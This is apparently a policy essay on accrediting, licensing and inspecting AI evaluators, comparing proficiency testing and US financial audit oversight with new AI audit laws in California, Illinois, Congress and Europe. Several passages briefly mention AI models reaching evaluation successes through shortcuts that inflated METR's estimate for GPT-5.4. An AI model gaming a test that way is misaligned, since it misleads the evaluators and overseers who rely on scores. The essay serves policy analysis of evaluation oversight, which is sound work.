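Good documents and a successful visit don't prove that a laboratory gets the right answer. Proficiency testing checks this more directly. An organiser sends the same item to many laboratories and compares each result with an assigned value, which can come from the way the organiser prepared the item, from expert laboratories or from the participants' consensus. Each laboratory then gets a z-score:

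z = (x − assigned value)/σ

Here x is the laboratory's result, and σ is the standard deviation that the organiser uses to judge results. A z-score is satisfactory if its absolute value is 2 or less, questionable if it is between 2 and 3, and unsatisfactory if it is 3 or more.

Suppose several evaluators measure how often a model completes a simulated cyberattack. The assigned value is 40% and σ is 5 percentage points. An evaluator that reports 52% gets z = (52 − 40)/5 = 2.4, which is questionable, so it should look for a cause. The rating depends heavily on σ. The same evaluator would have scored 2.0 and passed if the organiser had set σ at 6 points, or scored 3.0 and failed if σ had been 4 points.

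The scoring treats a result far from the assigned value as a sign of error, but in AI evaluation such a result may come from the best evaluator. Suppose participants tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, most of them using the standard harness, and the organiser took their consensus of 62.7% as the assigned value. With σ again at 5 points, an evaluator whose adapter enabled the model to score 99.9% would receive a z-score of 7.4.

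An organiser could avoid this by fixing the harness, but the exercise would then barely test skill at elicitation. The organiser could also plant a known flaw in a model and see which participants find it, or use the best verified result as the assigned value, on the reasoning that a model can't succeed at a task that is beyond it. With that last option, someone would still have to check the successes for shortcuts like those that cut METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 by more than half.

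### What carries over to AI

UKAS's *Laboratory accreditation* lists nine things that a laboratory's technical competence depends on. Most of them, including trained staff, proper sampling and accurate records, would apply to an AI evaluator with little change. A laboratory that finds a fault in its work must also consider whether the fault affected earlier results and, where necessary, tell its customers. An evaluator that found wrong answers in its answer key, as Epoch did, would have to do the same.

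Traceability to national standards is the item on the list that doesn't carry over to AI evaluation. The plastics laboratory can buy a reference tile, but there is no model with a certified level of ability at, say, helping to make a pathogen. There is no unit for that ability either. A score of 40% is a share of particular questions, and 40% on another evaluator's questions may mean something quite different. METR's time horizon is given in hours, but these are the hours people need to complete a chosen set of tasks, so an accurate clock doesn't make the result traceable.

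AI testing lacks standard units and reference materials, but ISO/IEC 17025 allows for tests that can't be traced to a standard unit. The laboratory can instead rely on a clearly described method that everyone accepts. The Canadian flammability test for dolls is roughly of this kind, since its procedure defines what counts as too flammable. But when the procedure defines the quantity being measured, laboratories can compare results only if they follow the same procedure. The lack of units and reference materials therefore pushes AI accreditation towards fixed tests, which is the opposite of what many of its supporters want.

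The item under test is also less stable. A laboratory can keep a piece of plastic and test it again next year, but a developer can change a model, its instructions or its safety filters overnight, and an evaluator who reaches the model through the developer's servers may not notice. An accredited report would have to identify the version and settings tested, and it wouldn't cover the next update. Evaluators can store a copy of a model whose weights are public, but for the leading closed models they depend on the developer to keep the old version available.

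Measurement scientists are at an early stage with these problems. In September 2026 the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, opened a call for evidence to help decide which testing problems its new Centre for AI Measurement should address first (Crick, 2026, *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*).

### What accreditors have done for AI so far

The best-developed accreditation programme for AI checks how companies are managed and doesn't involve testing models. Certifiers audit companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard. Accreditors assess the certifiers against ISO/IEC 17021-1, which covers certifiers of management systems in general, and ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements specific to AI. Laboratories come under a different standard, ISO/IEC 17025, according to the list of standards in *Testing (excluding medical examinations)*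 from Cofrac, the French accreditor. A company can therefore hold an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate even if no accredited laboratory has tested its models.

In September 2025, seven certifiers were close to UKAS accreditation and twelve more were applying. UKAS assessors were observing audits in the UK, the United States, China and India. BSI, Britain's national standards body, was the first to be accredited and also holds a Dutch accreditation for the same work, according to ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025).

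Accredited testing of AI systems exists, but the clear cases are narrow. BixeLab's accredited testing covers biometrics. In late 2024 a research institute at Dong-Eui University in Busan added ISO/IEC TS 4213 to its scope under KOLAS, the Korean accreditation scheme, according to Asia Business Daily's *Dong-Eui University Busan IT Convergence Components Research Institute Expands AI Sector*. That specification deals with classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, such as scans that show a tumour and scans that don't. Each input has a right answer, so the laboratory can count errors, but much of what matters in a conversation with a chatbot has no right answer.

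It is unclear whether any laboratory has accreditation to test language models. With tens of thousands of accredited bodies in the world, one may well exist. Several organisations already sell tests or issue certificates:

- BSI launched a service in October 2026 along with schemes for high-risk biometrics and product risk management, according to Singal (2026), in *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*. It tests language models that a company has adapted, against measurable criteria set out in BSI's *AI Performance Assessment for Large Language Models*.
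- The Chinese laboratory CTTL has certified the capabilities of a car website's model, according to CAICT's *CTTL issued the first LLM capability evaluation certificate for automotive service platform*.
- The Korean telecoms company KT obtained a trustworthiness certificate for its language model in July 2026, as Yun (2026) reported.

None of these certificates by itself shows that an accreditor has approved the tests behind it. BSI's accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't show this either, because it covers the auditing of management systems rather than testing. A customer would have to check whether the laboratory's scope of accreditation lists the method.

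Test methods that could be listed in a laboratory's scope of accreditation are beginning to appear. The Standardization Administration of China's *人工智能 大模型 第2部分* (2025) sets out metrics and methods for testing large models' understanding and generation. The Korean research institute ETRI describes an international specification, ISO/IEC 42119-8, for evaluating chatbots and other text generators with benchmarks and other methods. International work of this kind is slow. A general overview of AI testing from the same series took five years and appeared in November 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *ETRI Establishes International Standard for 'AI Testing'*.

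UKAS brought accreditors, certifiers and standards bodies together in the AI Quality Infrastructure Consortium, whose chair, Adam Leon Smith, lists harmonised approaches to AI testing among its aims. If accreditors take on language models, published methods will be the easiest to include in a laboratory's scope of accreditation, so the first accredited laboratories may well run standard benchmarks. Evaluators who invent their own methods would have to convince an accreditor that those methods are valid, without reference materials to check them against.

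## How financial auditors are licensed and inspected

An accreditor mostly judges whether a laboratory can do good work. In the United States, the body that oversees the auditors of listed companies also inspects finished audits, publishes the faults it finds and fines firms. Fathom calls financial audit perhaps the closest analogy to the profession it wants for AI, and Brundage and colleagues want similar oversight of AI auditors. But financial auditors share many more rules than AI evaluators do, and some of the worst audit failures happened at firms staffed by licensed, competent people.

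### Who may sign an audit

American accountants need a licence as a certified public accountant to sign audits. State boards issue these licences and can take them away. Applicants usually need a degree, supervised experience and a passing score on a national examination.

An accountant's firm must also register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to audit a listed company. Congress created this non-profit corporation in 2002, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it. Registration alone is weak evidence of skill, because 863 of the 1,444 firms registered at the end of 2025 did no audits of listed companies or brokers, according to caalley's *Most PCAOB-registered firms don't do audits* (2026).

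The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 law that created the PCAOB, also sets independence rules. An audit firm can't keep a client's books, design its financial software, value its assets or act as its manager or lawyer. The partner in charge has to leave the client after five years. The company pays the auditor, but a committee of its independent directors hires the auditor and sets the fee, so the executives who prepared the accounts don't choose who checks them.

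EU law goes further and requires large companies to change their whole audit firm, normally after ten years, though countries can allow up to twenty if the company puts the work out to tender. A new firm has less reason to defend its predecessor's judgements, but it has to learn the company from scratch. Only a handful of evaluators can examine a frontier AI model, so a similar rule could soon leave a developer with nobody to hire.

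The PCAOB can punish poor audit work by fining the firm, canceling its registration or barring a partner from auditing. It also requires the firm to disclose the lead partner's name for each audit, as PCAOB's *Looking to the Future* explains. Investors can also sue the auditor. If a company sells new shares using audited accounts that turn out to be wrong, the auditor is liable unless it can show that it investigated reasonably.

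### A licence on top of a rulebook

Suppose a manufacturer reports $40 million of unsold stock. Under American accounting standards, known as GAAP, the company should generally value it at cost, or at less if the goods will sell for less. Neither the company nor its auditor can substitute a definition of value it thinks is better.

The auditor follows a separate set of auditing standards, which the PCAOB writes for listed companies. These normally require the auditor to attend a physical count of inventory, but the auditor decides which warehouses to visit, how many boxes to open and how hard to press management about goods that may never sell. The evidence must be sufficient and appropriate to support the auditor's opinion, and an auditor who sees a greater risk of error must do more work.

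Financial audit is therefore a poor precedent for licensing evaluators and letting them decide everything else. Licensed auditors can choose what work to do and how much, but other bodies have already decided what the accounts should show and, to a large degree, what counts as an audit. EY's audit of Facebook under the EU's Digital Services Act, where it had no equivalent of GAAP to apply, suggests that auditors depend heavily on such standards.

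Supporters of approving evaluators before setting test standards can point to accounting as a precedent. New York began licensing public accountants in 1896, decades before the profession's first official accounting standards in the United States appeared in the late 1930s. It is less clear that this worked well. Fathom notes that before the securities laws of 1933 and 1934, investors had no standardised way to verify what companies claimed about their finances.

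GAAP still requires judgement. Two careful auditors can disagree about forecasts, such as whether a bank's borrowers will repay or whether last year's phones will sell. An AI rulebook wouldn't have to settle every case to be useful, but it would have to settle enough that an auditor and a client couldn't make up their own definition.

### What Enron changed

Enron, an American energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding much of its debt in off-the-books partnerships. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other services. After Andersen staff destroyed Enron documents, a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice, and it stopped auditing listed companies in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but the firm had already collapsed.

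Andersen's auditors had licences, and GAAP already existed. In *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference*, Demetrios Logothetis recalls the later diagnosis that partners had stronger financial incentives of their own, local offices had grown more independent, and head office found it harder to enforce standards. Even when people at the firm knew the right accounting answer, it didn't reliably prevail. Testing the auditors' knowledge would not have revealed this problem.

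Before Enron, the big firms reviewed one another's work under a scheme run by their professional body. Congress replaced this with inspection by the PCAOB for audits of listed companies, and had the PCAOB write the auditing standards too. Only two of its board members may be certified accountants. The same law introduced or tightened the limits on consulting, the five-year rule for partners and the audit committee's control over hiring auditors.

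Andersen's collapse also reduced the number of giant audit firms from five to four. Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC now audit about 80% of the American stock market by value. A regulator can hardly shut one down without leaving many large companies short of an auditor, so closure, its most severe penalty, is its least credible threat. Hadfield and Clark's scheme for AI relies on the government being willing to revoke licences, and the government would face the same difficulty in a market with three or four capable evaluators.

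### What inspectors look for

The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and other firms at least every three years. Its inspectors pick audits mainly by risk, with some at random, and the firm has no say in the choice. They examine parts of each audit by reading the auditor's working papers and interviewing the team, according to PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025). If they think something is missing, they raise it with the firm in writing and consider its answer.

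Inspectors put their most serious findings in Part I.A of a public report. A Part I.A deficiency means they think the firm didn't have enough suitable evidence for its opinion when it signed. The accounts may still be right. An audit that skipped the count at the manufacturer's main warehouse is deficient even if every box was there. *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), published by the audit industry's own body, the CAQ, notes that only one of 312 audits reviewed in 2025 led to a company correcting its accounts. That is somewhat reassuring, but a company corrects its accounts only if somebody discovers the error.

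The inspectors also criticise firms' quality-control systems, but the PCAOB keeps these criticisms secret for 12 months and publishes them only if the firm hasn't fixed the problem. In September 2026 it published two sets of them (PCAOB, 2026). This gives firms a reason to fix problems, but clients and investors don't know about the criticisms during that year.

In 2025 inspectors looked at parts of 780 audits at 143 firms. *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026) gives the overall results, and *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the results for the six largest American firms.

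| Share of inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| Non-US firms outside the global networks | 81% | 76% | 58% |
| All inspected firms | 46% | 38% | 23% |

Inspectors target risky audits, so these figures don't measure the share of all audits that are deficient. They still show that a licence guarantees much less than people tend to assume. Every firm in the table was registered, yet in 2023 inspectors found serious gaps in 25 of the 29 BDO audits they examined.

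### Better audits or softer inspections?

Some people are suspicious of the fall from 20% to 8% at the four largest firms. George Kramer, a PCAOB lawyer for 12 years, asks in *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) whether the firms improved or the regulator became more lenient. In 2025, the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB, but the plan failed in the Senate. The SEC then replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members. Cuts of 9% to the budget and about 5% to the staff followed, according to Canadian Accountant.

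Kramer's main clue is the dates on the reports. A year earlier, all four firms' reports had the same date. This time they were spread over nine weeks, with EY's last. Firms can ask the PCAOB to change a draft report, so Kramer suspects it may have removed findings after firms objected. EY's results improved most, and the PCAOB's chair, the chair's chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant all used to work at EY. Kramer calls any explanation speculative, because the law keeps the exchanges between firms and inspectors secret.

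On the other hand, the new chair took office in February 2026, after the year of the inspections, though before the board approved the reports. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The 2025 figure also looks less unusual over a longer period, since the rate for the four firms was 12% in 2020, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. Deloitte's rate was 4% that year.

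Kramer puts the odds that chance alone explains the four firms' improvement at 1 in 14,000. Chance is an unlikely explanation, but the calculation can't show whether audits got better, inspections got easier, or inspectors chose different audits to review. Results elsewhere don't settle the question either. The rate at the global networks' firms outside the United States rose from 24% to 26%, and Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that findings in an international survey of audit regulators rose again in 2025.

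The PCAOB keeps its powers for now, but it is still changing how it uses them. In November 2026 it set up five enforcement units, including one called "super intelligence" (Bramwell 2026, *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division*). But its penalties in audit cases halved in 2025, to $17.6 million (JD Supra, *Executive Summary of Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity*). Penalties have depended heavily on who chairs the board. In three and a half years as chair, Erica Williams imposed 76% of all monetary penalties in audit cases in the board's 23-year history (Cornerstone Research, *PCAOB Enforcement Activity*).

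Logothetis also wants inspectors to focus on firms' quality-control systems and to use individual audits mainly to check how those systems work in practice. The argument is that a small, non-statistical sample of audits gives an incomplete view of a firm, and Andersen's history supports it. Yet Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* reports that the PCAOB has proposed dropping a rule, adopted in 2024, that requires the largest firms to have an outside expert evaluate those systems. *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the PCAOB also planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate.

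If an AI regulator published a failure rate for evaluators, the rate would be ambiguous in the same way, because it would depend on the regulator's strictness as well as the evaluators' work. The regulator could reduce this ambiguity by publishing how many draft findings it dropped and why, which American law prevents the PCAOB from doing.

### Stolen lists and shared answers

Inspections matter enough to audit firms that at least one has cheated on them. In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges that it had altered past audit work after receiving stolen information about which audits the PCAOB would inspect (SEC, *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data*, 2019). The leaks came from PCAOB staff who wanted jobs at KPMG (Debevoise, *KPMG Agrees to $50 Million Settlement for Using Stolen PCAOB Data*, 2019). One KPMG partner also tried to win a client with confidential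 information about another firm's inspection. After a later batch of leaks, colleagues reported the scheme before anyone could change the files.

The same case exposed cheating on KPMG's internal training exams. The SEC found that auditors at every level of seniority took part. It had ordered some of the exams after earlier misconduct. According to a later SEC announcement, one partner texted another pictures of the questions and answers in October 2018.

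EY's case was worse in one respect, because some of its auditors cheated on the ethics exam that accountants need to obtain or keep their licences. In 2022 the firm paid $100 million for the cheating and for misleading the SEC's investigators about it.

Cheating on a course makes a certificate weaker evidence of competence, especially when the candidate's employer runs the exam, though it doesn't prove that the person audits badly. The leaks suggest two precautions for AI. Evaluators could deposit a sealed copy of their records when they sign a report, so that nobody could improve the file before an inspection, and inspectors could wait before joining a firm they have inspected. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar waiting period for people who move in either direction between AI companies and their auditors.

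### Could someone inspect the AI auditors?

Suppose an AI evaluator reports in March that a model gave real help with a dangerous task in 5 of 100 attempts. In November, an inspector wants to know whether the evidence supported that report.

A PCAOB inspector rarely needs to repeat an audit. Auditors must keep working papers for seven years, in enough detail for an experienced outsider to follow what they did, and the underlying records, such as invoices, don't change. An inspector of AI evaluators could likewise do much of the job by reading logs. With full transcripts, the inspector could check whether the evaluator scored the attempts correctly, discarded inconvenient runs or mistook a shortcut for a success, as happened with METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4.

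The logs wouldn't show how the model would have responded to a better attack, which is usually what matters most for a dangerous ability. To find out, the inspector has to run new attempts on the model as it was in March. The developer would need to have kept the weights, hidden instructions, safety filters and tools, and the evaluator would need to have kept its harness. A digital fingerprint of these files, taken when the evaluator signed, would let the inspector confirm that nobody had altered them. The developer could keep the saved copy of the model and let inspectors use it on site, in line with the secure access that Brundage and colleagues propose for auditors.

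Even then, a second run won't exactly match the first, because a model's answers vary by chance. If the first 100 attempts produced 5 successes and the inspector's 100 produce 9, the standard error of the difference is √(0.05 × 0.95/100 + 0.09 × 0.91/100), or about 3.6 percentage points, so the 4-point gap could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 attempts on each side, the standard error would be about 1.1 points, and the same gap would be hard to attribute to chance. Running 1,000 attempts could be very expensive for long tasks by AI agents, so an inspector would probably repeat a few critical tests and rely on the logs for the others.

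Inspection is harder when the model changes, but still worthwhile. Brundage and colleagues want audit conclusions to expire automatically when an important assumption stops being true, for instance after a model update. An inspector could still examine an expired report to judge whether the evidence was good enough on the day the evaluator signed it.

Defining "good enough" is much harder. An inspector could hold evaluators to their own written plans, which would catch sloppy work but not a weak plan. Common minimum rules would catch more. They might require a set number of attempts, a stated budget, a serious effort to get the model's best performance and a search for shortcuts. These rules would be equivalent to auditing standards, and a regulator could write them without prescribing any test questions. Guidance from the government AI institutes already covers some of this for automated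 tests.

Without such rules, inspectors would judge evaluators by their own idea of good testing, and evaluators would soon learn what inspectors approve. Going Concern's *The PCAOB Won’t Be Wagging Their Disappointed Finger at Big 4 Firms* jokes that audit firms have once again worked out how to audit to the PCAOB's satisfaction. If AI evaluators did the same, the inspectors' preferences would amount to a fixed but unwritten test.

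An AI equivalent of GAAP is further off. Brundage and colleagues leave the metrics to auditors but also say that auditing needs meaningful safety standards to judge companies against. Both are possible if the standards set only the outcome, as in Hadfield and Clark's scheme. An inspector could then fairly easily check a company's claim that it had tested every model before release. But the inspector could check only that the auditor had reasons for its opinion on whether a model was safe enough to release.

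The PCAOB can inspect only a small part of the audits it oversees, but there are so few frontier developers that an AI inspectorate could review every important audit. There would then be no list of selected audits to steal. However, the inspectors would need the same rare skills as the evaluators and would probably earn less, so job offers like those behind the KPMG leaks would be a serious concern.

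Courts could help hold AI evaluators accountable, as they do financial auditors, but Fathom reports that nobody has settled who is liable when a system passes an evaluation and then causes harm. It argues that open-ended liability discourages evaluators from entering the market and leaves insurers with little basis for covering them. A court hearing a claim against a financial auditor can compare the accounts with GAAP and the auditor's work with auditing standards. If a model that had passed its evaluation helped someone carry out an attack, the court would have to decide after the event what a careful evaluator should have tried.

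## What laws and official schemes now require of AI evaluators

A listed company in the United States must hire an auditor, and that auditor must register with a body that can inspect and punish it. No American AI law yet imposes both requirements. California has created a way for AI evaluators to get official approval but doesn't require any company to hire one. Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an auditor every year from 2028, but no official body will approve the auditors. A draft bill in Congress would combine the two approaches.

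### California: approval without a duty to hire

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes it in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* as a voluntary, flexible framework that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The main deadline is 1 January 2028, by which California's Government Operations Agency must settle how evaluators apply to become independent verification organisations (IVOs), what criteria they must meet and how they can lose the designation.

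The final text of SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), defines an IVO as an auditor with demonstrated expertise in assessing an AI system's risks and in identifying the metrics and methods for doing so. The state's review therefore includes whether an applicant can choose good methods. Applicants must submit their qualifications and the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methods they propose to use. The agency must also consider whether applicants have enough technical staff, manage conflicts of interest and stay free of control by the companies they assess.

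Each IVO reports to the agency and the Legislature once a year, summarising its methods and listing any changes to the information in its application, including its benchmarks. An IVO could apparently replace a benchmark without telling the state until its next annual report. This resembles a laboratory's flexible scope, except that SB 813 doesn't require the agency to watch evaluators at work, though the agency could add such visits to its procedures.

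The company under assessment may pay the IVO at reasonable market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The agency has to publish its criteria, but the law doesn't require anyone to publish an IVO's findings about a particular model, so customers may not learn which systems did badly.

The agency's procedures for suspending or removing an IVO must cover false statements, conflicts of interest, missing documentation and cybersecurity lapses, among other things. A company that does badly in an assessment faces no penalty under SB 813 itself.

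### How SB 813 shrank

The bill's 2025 drafts gave companies a much stronger reason to seek certification by offering certified developers some protection from lawsuits over injuries and property damage. Under the final law, an audit that follows a standard identified by the state is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. A court would probably have let a developer mention a serious audit anyway, so this clause adds little. A developer might even fear that a critical audit would help the person suing it. Because the law neither protects developers from these lawsuits nor requires them to hire IVOs, demand for IVOs will have to come from customers, insurers or later laws.

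The state's role in SB 813 also shrank. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for a hearing on 1 July, describes an earlier version in which a seven-member commission would have written two tiers of standards for AI systems. One tier was for compliance with state law, and the other was for systems that go substantially further. IVOs would have judged systems against the higher tier. Summaries of SB 813 that mention a commission describe this version.

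The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, supported the commission because it could update standards that would soon be obsolete if lawmakers wrote them into a statute. The California Chamber of Commerce replied that no seven people could know enough to judge standards for health care, finance, transport and cybersecurity. It preferred established standards bodies, which bring together thousands of experts over many years. The Legislature removed the commission and both tiers before passing the bill on 30 August.

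California ended up closer to letting evaluators choose their methods, partly because business groups objected to officials writing the standards. The agency could still end up with standards, because it must convene working groups to help identify them. Those groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Hadfield and Clark's complaint about technical committees would apply to these groups too, and the engineers would work for the evaluators' customers.

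### A registry of auditors

A companion law, AB 1405, covers audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or carry out such an audit without registering with the Government Operations Agency. The law probably would not cover an experiment on whether a model helps people make a toxin, unless a company needed the experiment to show compliance.

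Auditors register by submitting paperwork and don't have to pass an examination. According to the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), they list any certifications they hold and describe their services in up to 500 words. They also submit an operating procedure that lists the standards they use and the basis for any claim that their protocols are accurate or valid. The agency publishes this information, apart from trade secrets, with a notice that registration isn't an endorsement.

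The law's competence and independence requirements apply to each audit. The team must collectively have the skills the audit requires. An auditor can't examine its own work or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, held material responsibility at the client for the subject of the audit. The final law forbids individuals to seek or accept a job with the client only while they are working on the audit, whereas a 2025 version would have barred auditors from taking one for a year afterward.

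Auditors' methods must follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", and for many AI systems there may be none. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to are still very difficult to build, and that people disagree about which risks matter most.

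The client receives a report that lists deficiencies, gaps in the evidence and anything in scope that the auditor didn't assess. The law doesn't require the client to publish it. The auditor must keep the supporting documents for at least ten years, so an investigator could later check the work. Anyone can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor after giving it a chance to correct the problem or contest the decision. Licensed accountants who follow their profession's rules count as meeting the requirements on reports and independence, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints against them.

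Running the registry may be expensive. California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) gives the agency's estimate for an earlier version of the bill, $5 million to $10 million a year. If 50 auditors registered and their fees had to cover the lower figure, each would pay $100,000 a year. A large accounting firm could afford that, but many small evaluators couldn't, so the state may have to subsidise the registry in its first years.

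### The governor's plan to require testing

On 18 November 2026 Newsom released recommendations that would add the missing duty to hire an evaluator. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes a plan in which the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent safety testing and verification during training, development and deployment. The state could also order a company to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency.

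Gillian Hadfield was one of the four outside experts who advised on the plan. The plan has the same basic division of labour as Hadfield and Clark's scheme, and evaluators could still choose their tests if the baseline standards set outcomes. If the standards name particular benchmarks instead, California would be standardizing the tests.

The recommendations have no legal force yet. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on outside audits of frontier AI, wants Newsom to act sooner by calling a special session or using existing powers. Newsom has already ordered agencies to speed up their work on SB 813 and AB 1405, so the criteria for IVOs could arrive before 2028.

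### Illinois: a duty to hire without approval

Under Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, large AI developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have substantially complied with the law. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 and applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, finds the law very similar to those of California and New York except for the audits.

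Illinois requires the auditor to have "demonstrated competence" but has no accrediting body to decide who has it, so the developer will have to make the first judgement when it chooses a firm. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that competence includes experience of employing or contracting with technical experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify partly by bringing in outside specialists.

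Latham & Watkins expects few qualified auditors at first. Financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or the independence the law requires. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay for the audit but can't make payment depend on the result.

The auditor's main job is to check compliance, which is narrower than judging whether a model is safe. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* requires each large developer to write, publish and follow its own safety framework. Suppose a developer commits in its framework to asking every new model 200 biology questions before release. The auditor can check that the company asked the questions, recorded the answers and gave someone the authority to stop the release. The company might still have complied even if the questions were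 too easy to reveal a dangerous ability. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail and can recommend improvements, so a determined auditor could point out that the questions were too easy. But the law doesn't require auditors to run their own tests of the model.

### Which auditing standards apply to AI?

Illinois auditors must work "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", according to the California committee's summary of the law. In American accounting, generally accepted auditing standards are a specific set of rules for auditing financial statements, and they don't cover how to find out whether a model can help someone make a weapon.

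The accounting profession's attestation standards are a better fit, because they cover reports on things other than past accounts. AB 1405 lists them among the rules accountants must follow when they audit AI. ISAE 3000, which Brown recommends, is a similar international standard. An auditor using such standards still needs criteria, which in Illinois come from the law and the developer's framework. If the framework commits the developer only to reducing risk to an "appropriate" level, the auditor has to define "appropriate" or accept the company's definition, as EY sometimes did in its audit of Facebook.

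The phrase could also come to mean whatever AI auditors accept, such as the assurance levels proposed by Brundage and colleagues. That would let the standards develop with the field, but in the first few years a developer and its auditor could strongly influence what counts as accepted. The attestation reading seems more likely to prevail at first, because accounting firms already have working procedures for it. That reading would also give those firms an advantage over technical groups like METR.

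Illinois makes it harder to check the auditors' work later. Auditors can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents, but the developer may require them to read it on site and may limit their notes and copies. Developers have good reasons to protect their secrets, but an auditor who can't copy a test log can't keep it as evidence. Unless the developer keeps the log, nobody can later inspect the audit the way the PCAOB inspects financial audits. The developer must keep the full audit report for as long as the model is deployed plus five years, but the report is much less useful than the evidence behind it.

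The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. That is more than either Californian law requires, although the developer makes the redactions. The California committee describes a different arrangement that Anthropic proposed in June 2026. The evaluator would publish its own review of the developer's risk report, say whether the redactions were appropriate, and remain free to criticise the developer as long as it did not disclose confidential information.

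If a developer breaks the law, the Illinois Attorney General can seek a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a developer with annual revenue of $500 million, those fines are at most 0.2% and 0.6% of revenue, so a damaging public report may worry it more. No one approves auditors, so there is no approval to revoke if an auditor is careless.

### The federal draft and other states

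The Great American AI Act would close that gap. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it in June 2026 as a discussion draft, which lawmakers circulate for comment before introducing a bill. Under the draft, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license IVOs and set their qualifications, conflict-of-interest rules, and standards of practice. It could also suspend or revoke their licences.

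Large frontier developers would have to hire a licensed IVO to audit them twice a year. The IVO would check compliance, as in Illinois, but would also assess whether the developer's safety framework, governance and monitoring were adequate. An IVO could therefore object to the 200 easy questions even if the company had asked all of them. The Center would review the results, publish aggregate findings and refer possible violations to the Attorney General or other regulators.

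*A view from DC*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reports that the draft would give the Center $100 million a year. That budget would help with the staffing problem that Hadfield and Clark worry about. IAPP also points out that the audits would happen after training and that no federal agency could veto a model's release. If an IVO found a serious danger, the government would have to rely on enforcement action, which could take much longer than a launch.

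If Congress passed the draft, a developer might need only the federal audits to comply with Illinois law, because Illinois lets its emergency management agency accept compliance with substantially equivalent federal rules in place of the state's own. For now, the federal government offers a voluntary review of new frontier models under an executive order that President Trump signed in June.

Other states have not gone as far. Virginia has ordered a study. Connecticut's SB 5, a broad AI bill, includes a pilot programme for independent verification. The Framework (2026), a policy newsletter, reported in May that the bill had passed the Senate 32 to 4 and the House 131 to 17, and that Governor Ned Lamont intended to sign it. Ohio lawmakers have proposed an IVO scheme. TechNet, a technology trade association, argues that developers could face conflicting definitions of best practice if each state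 writes its own. That objection is stronger against separate state standards for AI systems than against separate state lists of approved evaluators, because one evaluator could apply to join every list.

### Britain and the European Union

Outside the United States, officials mostly leave the choice of evaluator to the developer. A British consortium launched in June 2026 supports the government's plan for an AI assurance profession, but it doesn't license evaluators or require anyone to hire them. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models. These evaluators need expertise in the relevant risk, experience of testing models and adequate information security. The developer decides who meets these criteria, and can go without an outside evaluator if the model is similar to one already shown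 to be safe or if an early search finds nobody suitable. In June 2026 the EU also established a panel of 60 independent experts who can formally alert the European Commission to a dangerous model. Stan reports that an alert activates the Commission's powers to investigate, and that a third of the panel's members can ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer.

### Approve first or require first?

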